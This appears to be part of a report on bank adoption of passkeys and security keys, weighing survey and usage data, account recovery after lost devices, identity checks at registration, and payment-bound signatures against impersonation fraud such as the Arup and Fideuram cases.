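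The polling company Sapio Research interviewed 11,000 adults in ten countries for the alliance's survey in April 2026. Three-quarters had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts, and 49% said they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time. All of them answered online and regularly logged in to online services, so the survey leaves out people who bank by telephone because they avoid the internet.

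Measured passkey use is lower than people report. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) uses data from nine large member companies. Their customers had set up a passkey on 36% of eligible accounts and used passkeys for 26% of all logins, according to Biometric Update's *New benchmarking tool shows passkeys boost conversion success*. Muncaster reports that Dashlane, a password manager company, analysed its users' logins up to June 2026 and found that passkeys accounted for 28% of them at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. People who pay for a password manager probably care more than most about security, so the share among ordinary customers may well be lower.

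Companies show the same gap between having passkeys and using them. In the alliance's survey of 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees, 68% said their organisations had deployed passkeys or were deploying or piloting them. Yet 57% said their staff mostly logged in with a password, alone or with a code or app prompt, while 30% said passkeys were the usual method and 12% said smart cards or certificates were. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by Yubico and Okta, which both sell login products. It found that 43% of security professionals still used passwords at work, although 87% knew about passkeys.

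Some banks have moved customers to keys by removing the alternative. In July 2024 Singapore's main retail banks agreed to phase out one-time codes within three months for logins by customers who had a digital token in their app (The Star's *Singapore banks to phase out use of OTP for login* (2024)). Customers with physical tokens kept them. In Australia, CommBank (2025) began requiring app users to approve every website login in the app. In India, Visa's payment passkeys have gone live at five state banks, according to a Tech Times report listed in the FIDO Alliance's *Banking's Authentication Problem Has Changed*.

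### Whether account takeovers have fallen

The evidence that keys reduce account takeovers is weaker than the evidence that organisations are adopting them. The summary of the alliance's survey lists "35% reductions in helpdesk costs" among the results of deployment, but the survey question shows that 35% of the organisations rolling out passkeys had seen fewer help-desk requests for password resets. The size of the reduction may have varied widely among them. Similarly, 32% reported fewer phishing incidents. About two-thirds did not, perhaps because it was too early or because most of their logins still used passwords.

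The *Passkey Index* reports a measured fall of up to 81% in login-related help-desk incidents. The 81% figure is probably the best result among the nine companies. Fewer forgotten passwords could explain the fall without any change in fraud.

About 17% of the consumers surveyed knew that at least one of their accounts had been compromised in the past year. The same people reported whether they used passkeys, but the alliance did not publish a comparison of the two. A comparison could have come closer to answering the question, but it would be hard to interpret because people whose accounts have just been broken into have a strong reason to set up a passkey.

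According to Finextra's *CommBank strengthens online security as customer scam losses drop*, CommBank has reported that its customers' scam losses dropped by more than 70%. The bank attributes this to a series of measures, including CallerCheck, and has an interest in showing that they work. Scam losses also mostly involve customers who were deceived into paying, while an account takeover involves a criminal who logs in as the customer. Westpac, which is introducing SafeCall gradually, could produce better evidence by comparing account takeovers among customers who have it with those among similar customers who are still waiting.

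### Lost phones

Anyone who replaces voice and video with keys has to decide what happens when a customer loses the key. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, a third of organisations called device recovery a barrier to adopting passkeys. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the alliance, says in Biometric Update's *With passkey sign-in secured, FIDO Alliance looks to frontier of digital credentials* that logins have progressed but account recovery still needs work. A bank that issues a new key to anyone who sends a plausible selfie undoes the protection keys provide, as does a careless help desk.

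Recovery can be less secure than the key it restores, as at DBS, Singapore's largest bank. According to DBS's *Seamless Security*, a business customer can reinstall the token with one code sent by email and one sent by text. An impostor would also need the customer's login details, so the attack isn't trivial, but criminals can steal the details and both codes remotely, which they can't do with the key itself. For personal customers, DBS adds a face check through the national identity system to the two codes, according to its *Strengthening Digital Token Setup with Singpass Face Verification*. The customer's face therefore matters during token setup, the one point at which a deepfake could let an impostor take over the account.

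The best reply is a spare key. Suppose 4% of customers lose their phone in a given year and 2% lose a security key that they keep in a drawer. If the two losses are independent, the share who lose both is

$$0.04\times 0.02=0.0008$$

or 800 customers in a million instead of 40,000. These figures are invented, and the losses wouldn't be independent for someone who kept both in the same bag. Still, a bank that had only 800 cases a year could afford to see every one of them in person. Synchronised passkeys reduce the number in a similar way. The DBS business token can't benefit from this, because the bank allows it on only one device at a time.

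In-person identity checks suit banks with branches as well as help desks, and CommBank already lets customers who have trouble with the new login visit a branch. App-only banks have no branches, and rural customers of other banks may live hours from one. In these cases, a bank could use a government wallet, a post office or, as with help-desk resets, a delay with warnings to the customer.

Banks can accept weak proof for disabling a key and save the strict check for adding a new one. According to DBS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Hong Kong customers, someone who has lost a phone can call a hotline to have the token disabled. An impostor who made that call would inconvenience the customer but couldn't get into the account.

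### Customers without a smartphone

Nearly all the call services in the table depend on a smartphone. DBS customers with physical tokens can't yet approve calls, though the bank says it is working on this. ANZ customers who don't use the app can't use Caller Check. Voiceprints have an advantage here because they work from any landline.

Any exception for customers without smartphones also helps impostors, who can claim not to have one. The bank can usually check this claim against its records. If they show that the customer used the app yesterday, the agent should treat the claim as a warning rather than ask easier questions. Only customers who have never registered a device would then go through the older check, and the bank could set lower limits on what that check allows. It could also give these customers a free physical token, although they can be tricked into reading out the codes that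 some tokens display.

### The first registration

A passkey can't establish the identity of the person who registers it. One man opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO with altered selfies. If the bank had offered him a passkey for each account, he could have registered them all, and they would have kept everyone else out, including the people whose names were on the accounts.

Banks are therefore adding face checks while moving logins to keys. NAB introduced one to stop criminals opening accounts with documents stolen from letter boxes or bought online. A wallet could replace the selfie, but its issuer would then have to check the person's identity. That would still be an improvement if a government office checked each person once, in person, and a hundred companies relied on the result, though the office would become a very attractive target. In the alliance's survey, 39% of organisations with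 passkey plans said they would immediately stop using passwords if a trusted standard linked passkeys to verified digital identities, though people often promise more in surveys than they go on to do.

### A genuine signature on a fraudulent payment

White (2026) argues in *Authentication does not equal authorization* that a passkey confirms who logged in, not what they intended. NIST uses "authentication intent" in a narrower sense, to mean that the user did something deliberate, such as pressing a button, so that malicious software can't use the key unnoticed. Arup's employee would have met that standard for all fifteen transfers, because he meant to send the money.

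The usual answer is a signature that covers the payment. The bank puts the payee and the amount into the message that the customer's phone signs:

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(H(\text{challenge},\ \text{payee},\ \text{amount})\big)$$

If an impostor alters a payment on its way to the bank, even by one digit of the account number, the signature no longer matches and the bank refuses the payment. The phone also shows the customer the payment details before they approve it, but this doesn't help a customer who believes the impostor's story.

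A company can get more protection by requiring the person who makes a request to sign it. For example, the chief financial officer might have to enter the payee, amount and reason in the payment system and sign them with a key before a clerk may act. Someone impersonating the officer on a video call could not produce that signature, and the clerk could simply ask for it, even from someone too senior to question. This would probably have stopped the first transfer at Arup.

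Fideuram is a harder case because its chairman was deceived and would have signed. The rule would have helped only if it had also applied to the chief executive of the parent bank, whose name was on the first WhatsApp message. The lawyer worked for another firm and had no key that Fideuram could check, so Fideuram would still have needed a call-back to verify that part of the story.
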